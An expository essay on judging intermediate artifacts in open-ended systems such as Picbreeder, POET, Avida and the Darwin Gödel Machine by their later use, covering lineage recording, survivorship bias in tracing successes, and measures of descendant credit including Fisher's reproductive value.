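# Judging stepping stones by later use: lineage, transfer and delayed credit in open-ended systems

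## Why intermediate results are judged by what later came of them

An open-ended system keeps producing new things, and often new tasks, without a fixed final goal. Biological evolution is the standard example, and researchers in artificial life and machine learning have built small computer versions of it whose every step they can inspect. These systems are hard to evaluate because an observer can't score an intermediate result by its distance from a goal. One alternative is to judge the result by its later use, meaning what people or programs went on to make from it.

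Picbreeder, which opened in 2007, was a website where visitors bred pictures. In each session, a visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the program returned a new set of offspring with random changes (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). The visitor repeated this until a picture pleased them, then published it. Anyone else could branch from a published image by starting a new session from it, and the site kept both the original and the result. A small neural network drew each image by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. An algorithm named NEAT mutated these networks, starting with very small ones and occasionally adding parts. By August 2010 the site held more than 7,500 published images, and 88.1% of them were branches of earlier ones. The average image had about 151 generations of breeding behind it, compared with about 20 in a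 single session.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains walkers to cross them in the same run, without a person selecting courses or walkers. The program starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps. It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones (wider gaps, taller stumps, rougher ground) and admits only those on which a current walker scores between 50 and 300 points, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. It trains each walker on its own course. At intervals, it also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better. In the main experiments, up to 20 courses were active at once, and the oldest were removed to make room for new ones.

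The same terms fit both systems. An *artifact* is any product that a system stores and can build on, such as an image, a walker or a course, or, in other systems, a program or a research paper. The *archive* is the collection of stored artifacts from which new ones can start. An artifact's *lineage* is the chain of ancestors that leads to it from a starting point, and its *clade* is the artifact and all its descendants. *Transfer*, or goal switching, means moving a solution developed for one task to another, where it replaces a worse one. With transfer switched off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class.

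### The stepping-stone argument

A *stepping stone* is an artifact from which someone or something later made a more valuable one, whether or not the two look alike. Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, report much the same definition, in which stepping stones are intermediate solutions that need not be optimal but contribute to better final outcomes. Both definitions depend on later results, so nobody can apply the term with confidence when the artifact first appears.

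The best-known example is a picture of a car bred on the website Picbreeder. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of lecture slides, Stanley says he picked an alien face on the site because he wanted more alien faces. As he bred it, the eyes moved down the picture and became wheels. If he had been looking for a car, he would never have selected the alien face, because it does not look like one. He would not have created the alien face either, so the car depended on another user having already done so for their own reasons.

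Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman built a general argument on cases like this, in papers on search algorithms and in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Their first premise is that interesting results are rare. Nearly every randomly generated Picbreeder network produces a shapeless pattern, so nobody reaches a car in one jump, and any search has to pass through intermediates. Their second premise is that these intermediates often do not resemble the result. Stanley gives the teapot, the penguin, Jupiter and the lamp as other examples, and says that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product". A search that ranks candidates by closeness to a goal and discards the low-ranked ones therefore throws away the ancestors it needed. Researchers call a goal that misleads a search in this way deceptive.

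Distance to a goal is therefore a poor estimate of an intermediate's worth. Measuring that distance more exactly does not help, because an ancestor that doesn't resemble the goal then scores even lower. If people could not have picked out the alien face by resemblance or foresight, the evidence of its worth has to come from what they later bred from it.

That last step goes a little beyond what Lehman and Stanley mainly wanted, which was a rule for searching. Their rule was to keep whatever is new. In their novelty search algorithm, a candidate scores well if its behaviour lies far from behaviours already seen. In his lecture *Quality diversity*, Mouret writes the score as ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, μⱼ), the average distance d from candidate x to its k nearest neighbours μⱼ in the current population and the archive. An observer can compute novelty at once, without waiting for descendants, but it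 is a stand-in for usefulness and sometimes a bad one. When the space of possible behaviours is large, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that never lead to anything useful, as *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) points out.

The premise about resemblance also rests on one-sided evidence. Stanley started from successes and traced them backwards, which shows that odd-looking ancestors can lead somewhere but not how often they do. He did not show the odd-looking images that led nowhere. Counts from the whole site are more informative, though they concern popularity rather than resemblance. Secretan and colleagues defined a top-rated category of 763 images, each with at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Most of those images did not have top-rated parents, so a site that kept only its favourites would have lost much of the ancestry of its later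 favourites. Yet top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for images in general. An image's current appeal was therefore somewhat informative about its descendants' success, although part of the gap may exist because the front page displayed the favourites.

### Turning old discoveries into targets

If resemblance to a target is misleading, a search for a particular image should fail even when the algorithm can produce that image. Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* by taking six images that Picbreeder users had already evolved with NEAT and setting each as a target for the same algorithm. Any failure therefore couldn't be explained by NEAT being unable to produce the images.

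The main change was to replace the human chooser with a formula that compares the candidate and target images on a grid of 128 × 128 points, using grey level and the change between neighbouring points. For each feature, with candidate value c and target value t, the difference is d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|). The error is the average of these differences, and fitness is 1 minus the error squared. A run succeeded if its fitness passed 0.75. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. Each generation had 150 images, compared with the 15 a Picbreeder user saw. In the table, the figures for the original discovery are in brackets.

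| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean generations in successful runs | Mean network connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | none (5) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none (90) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 | none (74) | none (57) |

The Warp row is perhaps the most interesting, because users had reached that image in five generations with a network of 12 connections, so neither a long ancestry nor a large network explains the twenty failures. A broken formula is also an unlikely cause, because when Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct network structure for the Simple image and left it only the connection weights to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

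Woolley and Stanley base their explanation on a comparison of two routes to the Eye. The user who first found it passed through roughly seven generations of shapes that look nothing like an eye. The only automated run that found it passed through pictures that did look like one, and took 4,840 generations. Woolley and Stanley think that rewarding resemblance favours small corrections to individual parts of the picture. Each correction adds to the network, and these additions accumulate, which would also explain the bloated networks in the successful runs.

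The comparison is uneven because the experimenters chose the Skull as a target only after Picbreeder had produced it. It took seventy-four generations to find something worth publishing, and finding that particular picture on request could take far longer by any method. Woolley and Stanley partly concede this. They remark that a person who tries to re-evolve the Skull from scratch will find it virtually impossible, and they suggest that Picbreeder's real result is its steady supply of interesting images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that aiming by resemblance fails here, but it is no evidence that undirected search would hit the same targets.

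POET provides a similar case outside pictures. Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimiser. On three such courses, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where a solution needs 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of hard obstacles, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried training walkers on courses that grew steadily harder towards the target, with the same computing budget. This often worked for the easiest class of targets but failed for the two harder ones. As with the pictures, however, the targets were all courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

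### Two ways of hitting the target after all

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the Picbreeder targets with a different kind of search, called quality diversity, which maintains a large set of solutions that are good but unlike one another. They used MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell. In Mouret's slides on the search for the Skull, the features are the complexity of the network and of the image. Gaier and colleagues report that MAP-Elites far outperformed objective-based search at matching user-evolved images.

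Similarity to the target still decided which candidate won a cell, but a simple, dissimilar image no longer had to beat a complex, similar one to survive. Measuring distance was therefore not fatal in itself, and the damage in 2011 seems to have come from discarding the simple, dissimilar images. It is less clear how much credit belongs to diversity itself. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) notes that Gaier and colleagues compared their method only with a search on a single similarity score, and that few studies of quality diversity include a search with several objectives.

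A harder challenge came from a group that includes Stanley and Lehman. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw the Skull by gradient descent, the standard method of deep learning, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The copy was practically identical, even though only distance to the target had guided the search. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, which also appears on Stanley's slides, that one can find such things only by not looking for them. However, gradient descent failed on the irregular networks that NEAT had grown, and worked once Kumar and colleagues had rearranged the same structure into regular layers. It also needed the finished Skull, point by point, as training data, so somebody had to discover the Skull first.

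Kumar and colleagues then drew the activity of each unit inside the two networks as an image, which is possible because every unit responds to each point of the picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the internal images are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Altering a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while altering one in the copy smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to ancestry. In the skull's lineage, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and finally the skull, so the skull network inherited structure that had already evolved in its ancestors.

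The internal difference has practical effects. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained both kinds of network on one region of an image for 30 cycles, for instance by opening and closing the Skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the region they had left alone. The Picbreeder networks suffered much less damage on all four changes that suited their structure. On a fifth task, an X painted across one side of the Skull, every network degraded badly. Most of these changes came from varying the Picbreeder networks' own weights, which could have biased the test in their favour, but their advantage persisted on two changes that came from an image-editing model, a smaller nose and a different open mouth.

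Such structure may not require open-ended search. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used ordinary gradient descent to train networks on the same pictures, but added a second network that rewarded the first for regular, compressible internal activity. The resulting networks were visibly more orderly. Stanley co-authored every experiment described so far except that of Gaier and colleagues, and much of the evidence comes from a handful of Picbreeder images.

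Still, the two Skulls make a better case for judging results by later use than the failures of 2011 did. They are the same picture, so any judge who scores them on appearance must give them equal marks, yet one is a far better starting point for further pictures. Inspecting the networks can reveal this when they are small enough to draw unit by unit. For most artifacts, the practical test is to see what others build on them.

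### The price of waiting

*Credit delay* is the time between when an artifact is made and the later use that shows its value. Woolley and Stanley describe the Skull's ancestors as resembling, among other things, a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Anyone who scored those images when they were new would have recorded some simple shapes. Their importance became visible only when a later user reached the Skull, which might never have happened.

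Waiting to see what comes of a result is harmless for a historian of Picbreeder, but it is a problem for anyone monitoring a running system for *drift*, a gradual movement of what the system works on away from what people understand or value. People chose every parent in Picbreeder, so each step at least pleased someone. POET admits new courses by score and novelty, without human judgment, and could in principle drift far before anybody noticed. A monitor has to warn people while it is still easy to intervene. Later use accumulates only as the system builds on an artifact, and if the artifact is a bad one, that is what the warning is meant to prevent. A monitor could instead check immediately whether an artifact resembles results that people already value, but that check would have wrongly flagged the alien face.

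## Recording descent and tracing a success back to its ancestors

Judging an artifact by its later use requires a record of what came from what. Researchers in digital evolution, who study populations of self-copying programs, have written a shared file format for such records. ALife Data Standards' *Phylogeny Standard* requires each entry to have a unique number and a list of its nearest recorded ancestors. (A phylogeny is the whole set of ancestry relationships in a population.) Times of origin and destruction are optional. The required fields are enough to draw a family tree, but judging what an ancestor was worth takes more information.

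| Item to log | Why an analyst needs it later |
|---|---|
| Identity | To tell apart two artifacts that look the same |
| Parents | To walk up or down a lineage |
| Times of creation and removal | To order events and compare artifacts of the same age |
| Task | To notice when an artifact moved from one task to another |
| Score, with its date and the test behind it | To compare an artifact with its parent as things stood then |
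| Branches that died out | To compare successes with failures |

Many digital evolution platforms record descent with custom code. *Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodruigez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) describes a general-purpose library for this. The simulation sends the library a record of each birth, with the parent's number and the offspring's traits, and of each death. If the offspring's traits match the parent's, it shares the parent's number. Otherwise it gets a new one. The Python version, Phylotrackpy, exports each number with its ancestors and its start and end times by default, so users have to add scores and tasks themselves.

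The information in the last row of the table is the easiest to lose. To save memory, Phylotrack deletes a number's entry once no living individual carries that number or descends from it, leaving only the family tree of the survivors. Users can switch this off, but large simulations need to save memory. In a test with 100,000 individuals over about 40 generations, the library used 296 MiB even with deletion on. An archive of a few thousand pictures or programs is much smaller, so there is little reason to prune it.

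Some evolution experiments are too large for complete records of ancestry. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) concerns experiments on wafer-sized chips, some of which involve more than a quadrillion copying events. One alternative is to let each program carry its own evidence of ancestry. It inherits a string of marks from its parent and adds a random mark when it is copied, so two programs whose marks agree up to some generation and differ afterwards probably shared ancestors until about that generation. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) compares this method with exact tracking and finds circumstances in which each excels. However, the marks have a drawback for tracing failures, because an analyst can only read them from programs that somebody sampled.

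*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) shows how little history is recorded without exact tracking. The experimenters knew how many of the original founders still had living descendants (three at first, then two), and they reconstructed the rest of the history from specimens sampled at each stage of the experiment. The final specimen came after 20,212 cell generations.

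### Which artifacts count, and how many parents they have

Picbreeder kept every image from every published breeding session, but visitors to the site saw only the published one. The statistics that Secretan and colleagues report also leave out the intermediate images and any session that a user abandoned. The average published image had 9.75 ancestral sessions behind it (median 7), so its history is roughly ten steps long counted in sessions and a hundred and fifty counted in generations. When only sessions are counted, the alien's eyes could slide down the picture within a single step, and the lineage would not show the movement. Leaving out the abandoned sessions is more serious, because those are the failures.

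Evolution researchers have the same problem with individuals and genotypes. A thousand identical copies make a thousand entries if an analyst records every individual, but only one if the analyst records distinct genotypes. Dolson and colleagues point to earlier work in which this choice substantially changed the measured shape of the tree. Comparing the lineage lengths of two systems therefore means little unless both count the same unit.

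The shape of the record also depends on how many parents each artifact has. With one parent each, the record is a tree, and every artifact has exactly one path back to the start. With two or more, it is a directed graph, and the number of ancestors can double with each generation back until the paths start to merge. Phylotrack handles only one parent per artifact, while the shared file format allows a list of parents. In Picbreeder, a user could select up to 14 images within a session for the program to mate, but each new session branched from one published image, so the published record is a tree in which each link can contain a graph of matings.

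An ancestor's contribution is also less clear when offspring have several parents. Half of a robot's body may come from one parent and half from the other, or nearly all of it may come from one. These cases look the same in a record that lists both parents, unless it also shows which parent each part came from.

### Borrowing without a recorded parent

So far, descent has meant copying. Language models complicate this because they can reuse an idea without copying the artifact that contained it.

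*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive. A fixed procedure examines the logs of that agent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the agent makes the change to its own code. The resulting child has its parent's code plus one new feature, so the recorded parent is a fairly accurate account of the child's origin.

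*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor system in which the part of the agent that writes the modifications has access to the whole archive of earlier agents and their test results. The system still picks one parent for each child. Suppose that agent 12 contains a clever way of remembering past attempts, and that an agent on a distant branch reads the code and writes its own version. The parent field would not list agent 12, so an analyst could find no descendants of agent 12 and would never reach it by tracing back from the eventual winner.

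People do this too. A Picbreeder user could admire a butterfly and then try to breed one from an unrelated image, and the site would record only that image as the parent.

A system can at least log what the model read, including the archive entries in its prompt and the files it opened. But if all of these count as parents and the model reads the entire archive before each change, every old artifact becomes an ancestor of every new one, and ancestry no longer distinguishes between them. It seems better to record copying and reading as separate kinds of link. The copying links then give a minimum set of ancestors, and both kinds together give a maximum, apart from anything the model learned in training.

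Similarity between two agents does not show which reading links mattered, because agents built on the same language model may arrive at the same trick independently. A more direct test is to repeat the step many times with the suspected source removed from the archive and see whether the trick appears less often. This takes computing time, but an analyst could reserve it for the few links that a conclusion depends on.

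### Walking back from a success

Given a record of descent, tracing a successful artifact aₙ back to its starting point a₀ only requires following the parent links. For each ancestor aᵢ, the analyst notes the change in score from its parent, s(aᵢ) − s(aᵢ₋₁), and its distance from the final product, d(aᵢ, aₙ), on some measure of resemblance. If the stepping-stone argument is right, some score changes should be negative, and the distance should stay large until late in the lineage. Where artifacts have several parents, the analyst has to collect all the ancestors instead of following a single path.

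The most thorough example comes from Avida, a platform on which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave programs extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing speed by 32, while performing one of the simplest functions doubled it. Fifty populations of 3,600 programs started from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the functions, and 23 of the populations evolved EQU.

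Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent in one of these populations from the ancestor to the most common program at the end, counting as steps only the generations in which a child differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness (a program's expected rate of reproduction), 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the losses were below 3%, but two steps cut fitness by more than half. One of these, step 110, came immediately before EQU appeared and destroyed the program's ability to perform one of the simplest functions. Only two programs ever had this damaged version, and anyone ranking the population at that moment would have dismissed them.

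A harmful step on a winning lineage may have contributed nothing to the success, because a program passes on its defects together with its improvements. To check this, Lenski and colleagues undid the damaging mutation in the first program that performed EQU. The program lost EQU, so the mutation had been necessary in that setting. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and undoing it removed EQU in three of those five.

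These reversals are better evidence than the lineage alone because they separate an ancestor's contribution from its mere presence. They also suggest that harmful steps played a minor part. When EQU appeared, the parent program could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions, with a median of seven. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, none of 50 further populations evolved it, though they tested more genotypes on average. Most of the important stepping stones in Avida were therefore useful in their own right when they appeared. No particular one was essential, because EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded.

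Avida measures an ancestor mainly by its fitness, so a study of simulated robots is more informative about resemblance. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) evolved the bodies and movements of robots made of up to 20 modules. Fitness was the distance a robot covered in 20 seconds. They compared three searches: one that rewarded distance alone, one that also rewarded unusual bodies, and MAP-Elites, with a separate cell for each combination of rigid and jointed modules. They ran each search 30 times, with 100,000 evaluations per run.

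Nordmoen and colleagues collected all the ancestors of every robot in each final population and marked which cells of the grid those ancestors would have occupied. A robot's ancestors covered a larger share of the possible body types under MAP-Elites than under a search that rewarded distance alone or one with a reward for unusual bodies. MAP-Elites also produced the fastest robots. In the distance-only search, robots had far more ancestors, but these were less varied. The search with a reward for unusual bodies produced a fairly diverse final population, yet each robot in it descended from a much narrower range of bodies. One interpretation is that different body types coexisted in that search without building on each other, whereas under MAP-Elites a lineage could pass through several of them.

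A statistical model that predicted the best fitness from two measures of ancestry fitted the data closely, with an R² of 0.9084 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is less impressive than it sounds, because one measure adds up the ancestors' fitness and so partly contains what it is supposed to predict. Ancestry and best fitness also both build up during a run, which would make them correlate even if neither caused the other. The analysis starts from the final population, so it leaves out bodies that died out.

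The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a more recent lineage, made up of working software agents. Its main run produced 80 agents, one per iteration, and the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real code, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors, produced at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

These dips are weak evidence for stepping stones. The system tested most agents on no more than 60 tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, the rate measured on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, so two agents of equal ability could easily differ by that much. Nobody undid the changes at iterations 4 and 56 to see whether the final agent needed them, so either change could have been inherited without contributing to the final agent's success.

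Zhang and colleagues also found that the full system did better than a version that had no archive. However, the version without an archive always modified its latest working agent, even if an earlier one was better. Its poor results show that being stuck with a bad change hurts performance. To learn whether branching from low-scoring agents helps, one would need to compare the full system with a version that always branches from the best agent so far.

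### Why tracing from successes misleads

All of these traces have the same weakness as Stanley's story of the car: they start from something that worked. Most artifacts in most systems are unimpressive, so many successes will have unimpressive ancestors whether or not those ancestors helped. Someone deciding what to keep or build on needs to know how often an unimpressive artifact leads to a success, which can differ greatly from how often a success had an unimpressive parent.

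In Picbreeder, a top rating seems to have been some guide to an image's potential, even though most top-rated images lacked top-rated parents. Only about one image in ten was top-rated (763 of roughly 7,500). If users had chosen parents without regard to rating, around 90% of the parents of top-rated images would have come from outside the category. The averages that Secretan and colleagues give imply a figure nearer 60%.

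| Parent image | Number of images | Top-rated children in all | Top-rated children per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated | 763 | about 280 | 0.37 |
| Not top-rated | about 6,740 | about 390 | about 0.06 |

The table, read from parent to child, shows that a favourite had about six times as many top-rated children as an ordinary image. This is a reason to show visitors the favourites first, even on a site like Picbreeder, which deletes nothing.

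Even the forward comparison depends on whether top-rated children are counted per image or per branching user. On average, 1.09 users branched from each top-rated image, compared with 0.27 for images in general, but both groups had about a third of a top-rated child per branching user. This calculation is rough because it counts users, some of whom published many branches. Still, it suggests that top-rated images had more successful children mainly because more people branched from them. People may have found these images through the front page or seen promise in them.

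Secretan and colleagues sorted parents by their ratings on the site at the time of their analysis. The site linked each image to its parent, so a popular child could have brought its parent visitors and votes. A parent that is highly rated in the final data may have been obscure when somebody branched from it. Only a dated log of ratings could rule this out.

The top-rated images had long ancestries, but so did nearly every image on the site. Top-rated images averaged 154 generations, compared with 151 for all published images, and the correlation between an image's generations and its average rating was only 0.088. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the top-rated images had more than 20 generations behind them. They take this to mean that a single user working alone would probably not have reached those images, and they may well be right.

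The same caution applies to dissimilar ancestors. Any lineage that accumulates random changes tends to move away from where it started, even one that ends in a shapeless blob, so it is not surprising that the car's ancestors did not look like a car. The dissimilarity would be informative if the ancestors of successful images differed more from their descendants than the ancestors of failed images did over the same number of generations.

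### Tracing the failures as well

The remedy is to trace failures as well as successes. An analyst decides what counts as a success before looking at any lineage, then samples artifacts that did not succeed, including extinct branches and abandoned sessions. The analyst traces each endpoint in both groups back to the start and records the same quantities, such as the share of steps that lowered the score. If that share is no higher among the successes, then a drop in score is not a sign of promise.

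An analyst can also run the comparison forwards, by separating all the artifacts that scored below their parents when new from those that scored above, then counting the fraction of each group that eventually had a successful descendant. If a system gives high scorers more chances to reproduce, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, the analyst should compare the groups per child. Otherwise the result partly reflects the system's rule for choosing parents.

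Avida allows a partial check of this kind. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, 18 of the 111 steps up to EQU were harmful (16%), as were 39 of the 233 steps after it (17%). Harmful steps were about as common after EQU evolved as before, so their frequency provides little evidence about what made EQU possible. A better comparison would use the 27 populations that never evolved EQU, but Lenski and colleagues don't give a matching count for them.

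Harmful steps are also frequent outside Avida. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated populations of RNA molecules and found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially helpful ones, without holding up progress. This was partly because later changes often made the harmful mutations beneficial. Some harmful mutations also accumulate by chance in any small population. A neutral model, a simulated history in which parents reproduce regardless of merit, can show how many to expect from chance alone.

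Two practical difficulties remain in choosing the failures. First, artifacts from the same run share ancestors, often most of them, so a success and a failure may have identical lineages until shortly before the end. Comparing separate runs avoids this, as does counting only the steps after the two lineages split. Second, some apparent failures are recent and may still have successful descendants.

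The closest thing to a full comparison is *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013), which compared ordinary Avida populations with populations in which the software replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or helpful one. Over the long term, the ordinary populations reached significantly higher fitness. The experimenters did not choose the populations for their success, so selection bias of that kind cannot explain the difference. The advantage shrank or vanished when they raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially.

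The same team then undid every harmful mutation on the winning lineages, one at a time. In a blog post about the work, Covert reports that in 50 populations that each evolved for 45,000 generations, there were only 36 cases in which a harmful mutation combined with a later one to produce a net gain. Only 11 of these were necessary for the population's further progress.

Together, these results show more clearly than any single lineage whether harmful mutations are good bets. Any one of them is a bad bet, since almost all lead to nothing useful. Yet a population that can never have harmful mutations ends up worse off, because a few bring large benefits that it could not have gained in time any other way. An archive can follow an equivalent policy by keeping low-scoring artifacts available while building mostly on better ones. Covert also thinks it is impossible to predict which harmful mutation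 will prove useful. If that holds for other systems, a record that leaves out unpromising artifacts will also leave out some future ancestors.

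## Counting and weighing the descendants of an artifact

An analyst can also read a record of descent forwards, from an artifact to everything that came of it. Several numbers can summarise these descendants, but they often conflict because popularity, family size and the quality of the later work are different things.

An invented example with eight artifacts shows how far the numbers can differ. Artifact A scores 60 on a test and has three children, which score 58, 57 and 59 and have no children of their own. Artifact B scores only 40. It has one child, which scores 45, one grandchild, which scores 62, and one great-grandchild, which scores 75.

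In the formulas below, i is the artifact being judged, cᵢ is its number of children, and nᵢ is its number of descendants. The index j runs over those descendants, sⱼ is the score of j, and d(i, j) is the number of steps from i to j. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, here 0.6.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct children | cᵢ | 3 | 1 | Frequent copying |
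| All descendants | nᵢ | 3 | 3 | A large family at any depth |
| Discounted descendants | Σⱼ γ^d(i, j) | 1.80 | 1.18 | A large family within a few steps |
| Best descendant | maxⱼ sⱼ | 59 | 75 | One outstanding success |
| Clade mean without the root | (Σⱼ sⱼ) / nᵢ | 58.0 | 60.7 | Consistently good descendants |
| Clade mean with the root | (sᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼ) / (nᵢ + 1) | 58.5 | 55.5 | Consistently good descendants and a good start |

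### What the choice of measure decides

Direct children are the easiest to count, but the count ignores everything after the first step, so A, with three dead ends, ranks above B, which led to a line of improvements. A count of all descendants includes the later steps, but it credits every artifact to each of its ancestors, so the artifact that scores 75 adds one to the totals of three others. The founder of an archive always has the highest total, even if it was very poor.

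Discounting gives each remote descendant less credit, because its qualities presumably owe more to recent changes than to a distant ancestor. In a bushy tree, however, a remote generation can have so many members that it still gets more credit in total than a near one. If every artifact has b children and credit is multiplied by γ at each generation, generation d contains b^d descendants with a combined weight of (bγ)^d. Lai, Lai and Liu (2026) point out in *Beyond the Node* that the total, including the root, stays below 1/(1 − bγ) only if bγ is less than 1. They use a γ of 0.8 in a program where a language model writes algorithms for routing and packing problems. With that discount, remote generations outweigh near ones once artifacts average more than 1.25 children each.

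Scoring an artifact by its best descendant comes closest to the definition of a stepping stone, which requires only one successor more valuable than the artifact itself. But this measure favors artifacts with many descendants. If the scores of all descendants came from the same bell curve, the best of ten would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. An artifact can therefore rank higher just because people branched from its clade more often.

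The clade mean doesn't automatically grow with the size of the family, but it penalises exploration, since one breakthrough among twenty failures gives a poor mean. In the example, B leads when the mean excludes the root and trails when the mean includes it, because B's own score of 40 lowers the mean. Excluding the root seems better for identifying stepping stones, since the aim is to judge an artifact by its descendants rather than by its own score.

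Another option is to measure gains over the starting artifact. In their work on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues needed to choose evolved agents that would be good at producing further agents. They used a growth score:

G(i) = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢ) γ^d(i, j)

The experiments used γ = 0.6 and considered only agents with at least three descendants, to reduce noise. With this measure, A scores −1.2 and B scores 6.16. The drawback is that large gains are easy when the starting agent is bad. In the same experiments, the initial agent scored 0 on a paper-reviewing task because its answers were in the wrong format, so a descendant that only fixed the format would show a large gain.

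A simpler way to correct for the advantage of large families is to give every starting agent the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues do this in a second measure, improvement@k, which is the best score among k generated agents minus the starting agent's score. But it requires new runs, so an analyst cannot compute it from an existing archive in which some artifacts had many more attempts than others.

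### Fisher's reproductive value

Biologists have had a formal version of this problem since 1930, when the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. Fisher asked how much an individual of a given age can be expected to contribute to the ancestry of future generations. The answer, relative to a newborn, is its reproductive value:

v(x)/v(0) = (e^(rx)/l(x)) Σ e^(−ry) l(y) m(y), summed over all ages y from x onwards

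Here l(y) is the chance of surviving to age y, m(y) is the expected number of offspring at that age, and r is the growth rate of the population. Fisher compared the calculation to finding the present value of a loan's repayments. In a growing population, a child born later counts for less because it will make up a smaller share of the total.

The discount in Fisher's formula therefore comes from the population itself, whereas an analyst who uses discounted descendants has to pick γ. Suppose that generations don't overlap and that the population grows b-fold in each. An individual's reproductive value is then proportional to the expected number of its descendants in generation d, divided by b^d, as d becomes very large, so it depends only on the distant future. The discounted count also includes every earlier generation, which is why A can score higher than B on it. If A's children never reproduce,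 A contributes nothing to the distant future, while B's line is still going after three steps.

Reproductive value is an expectation for individuals of a given kind, while the measures in the table describe what happened to one artifact. Two identical artifacts have the same reproductive value even if luck gives one fifty descendants and the other none. Reproductive value also treats all descendants in the same state alike, so it measures persistence rather than quality, and a mediocre artifact that is easy to copy could fill an archive with its descendants.

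Fisher's framework is more useful when artifacts have several parents. In a sexual species each parent passes on about half of its genes, so a great-grandchild inherits about an eighth of an ancestor's genes through each line of descent that connects them. These weights keep ancestry informative even after everyone descends from every ancestor whose line has survived.

### Direct children in Picbreeder

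The count of direct children can serve as a crude measure of success across thousands of artifacts. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, defined a Picbreeder image's fitness as its number of direct published descendants, meaning those that a single user evolved from it with no published image in between. They reasoned that an image gains such descendants only when users like it enough to start from it and then find a variation worth publishing. They acknowledged that front-page placement makes the count noisy.

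Huizinga and colleagues tested whether successful images had better-organised networks. A network is modular if its parts form groups that connect mostly within themselves, and hierarchical if a few parts influence many others. For each of 9,585 networks, they made ten random counterparts by adding parts to the network of the image's parent until the size matched, then compared the real network's modularity and hierarchy with the counterparts' averages. The real networks were significantly more modular and hierarchical than their counterparts, though the median differences were very small (0.0039 for modularity and 0.00018 for hierarchy).

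Modularity and hierarchy also had statistically significant but very weak correlations with fitness, measured by an image's number of direct descendants. The correlation was 0.026 for modularity and 0.037 for hierarchy, which account for about 0.07% and 0.14% of the variation in fitness. With nearly ten thousand images, even correlations this weak are statistically significant. They are little evidence that good internal structure was a major reason for an image's success, although a noisy measure of fitness would also weaken the correlations.

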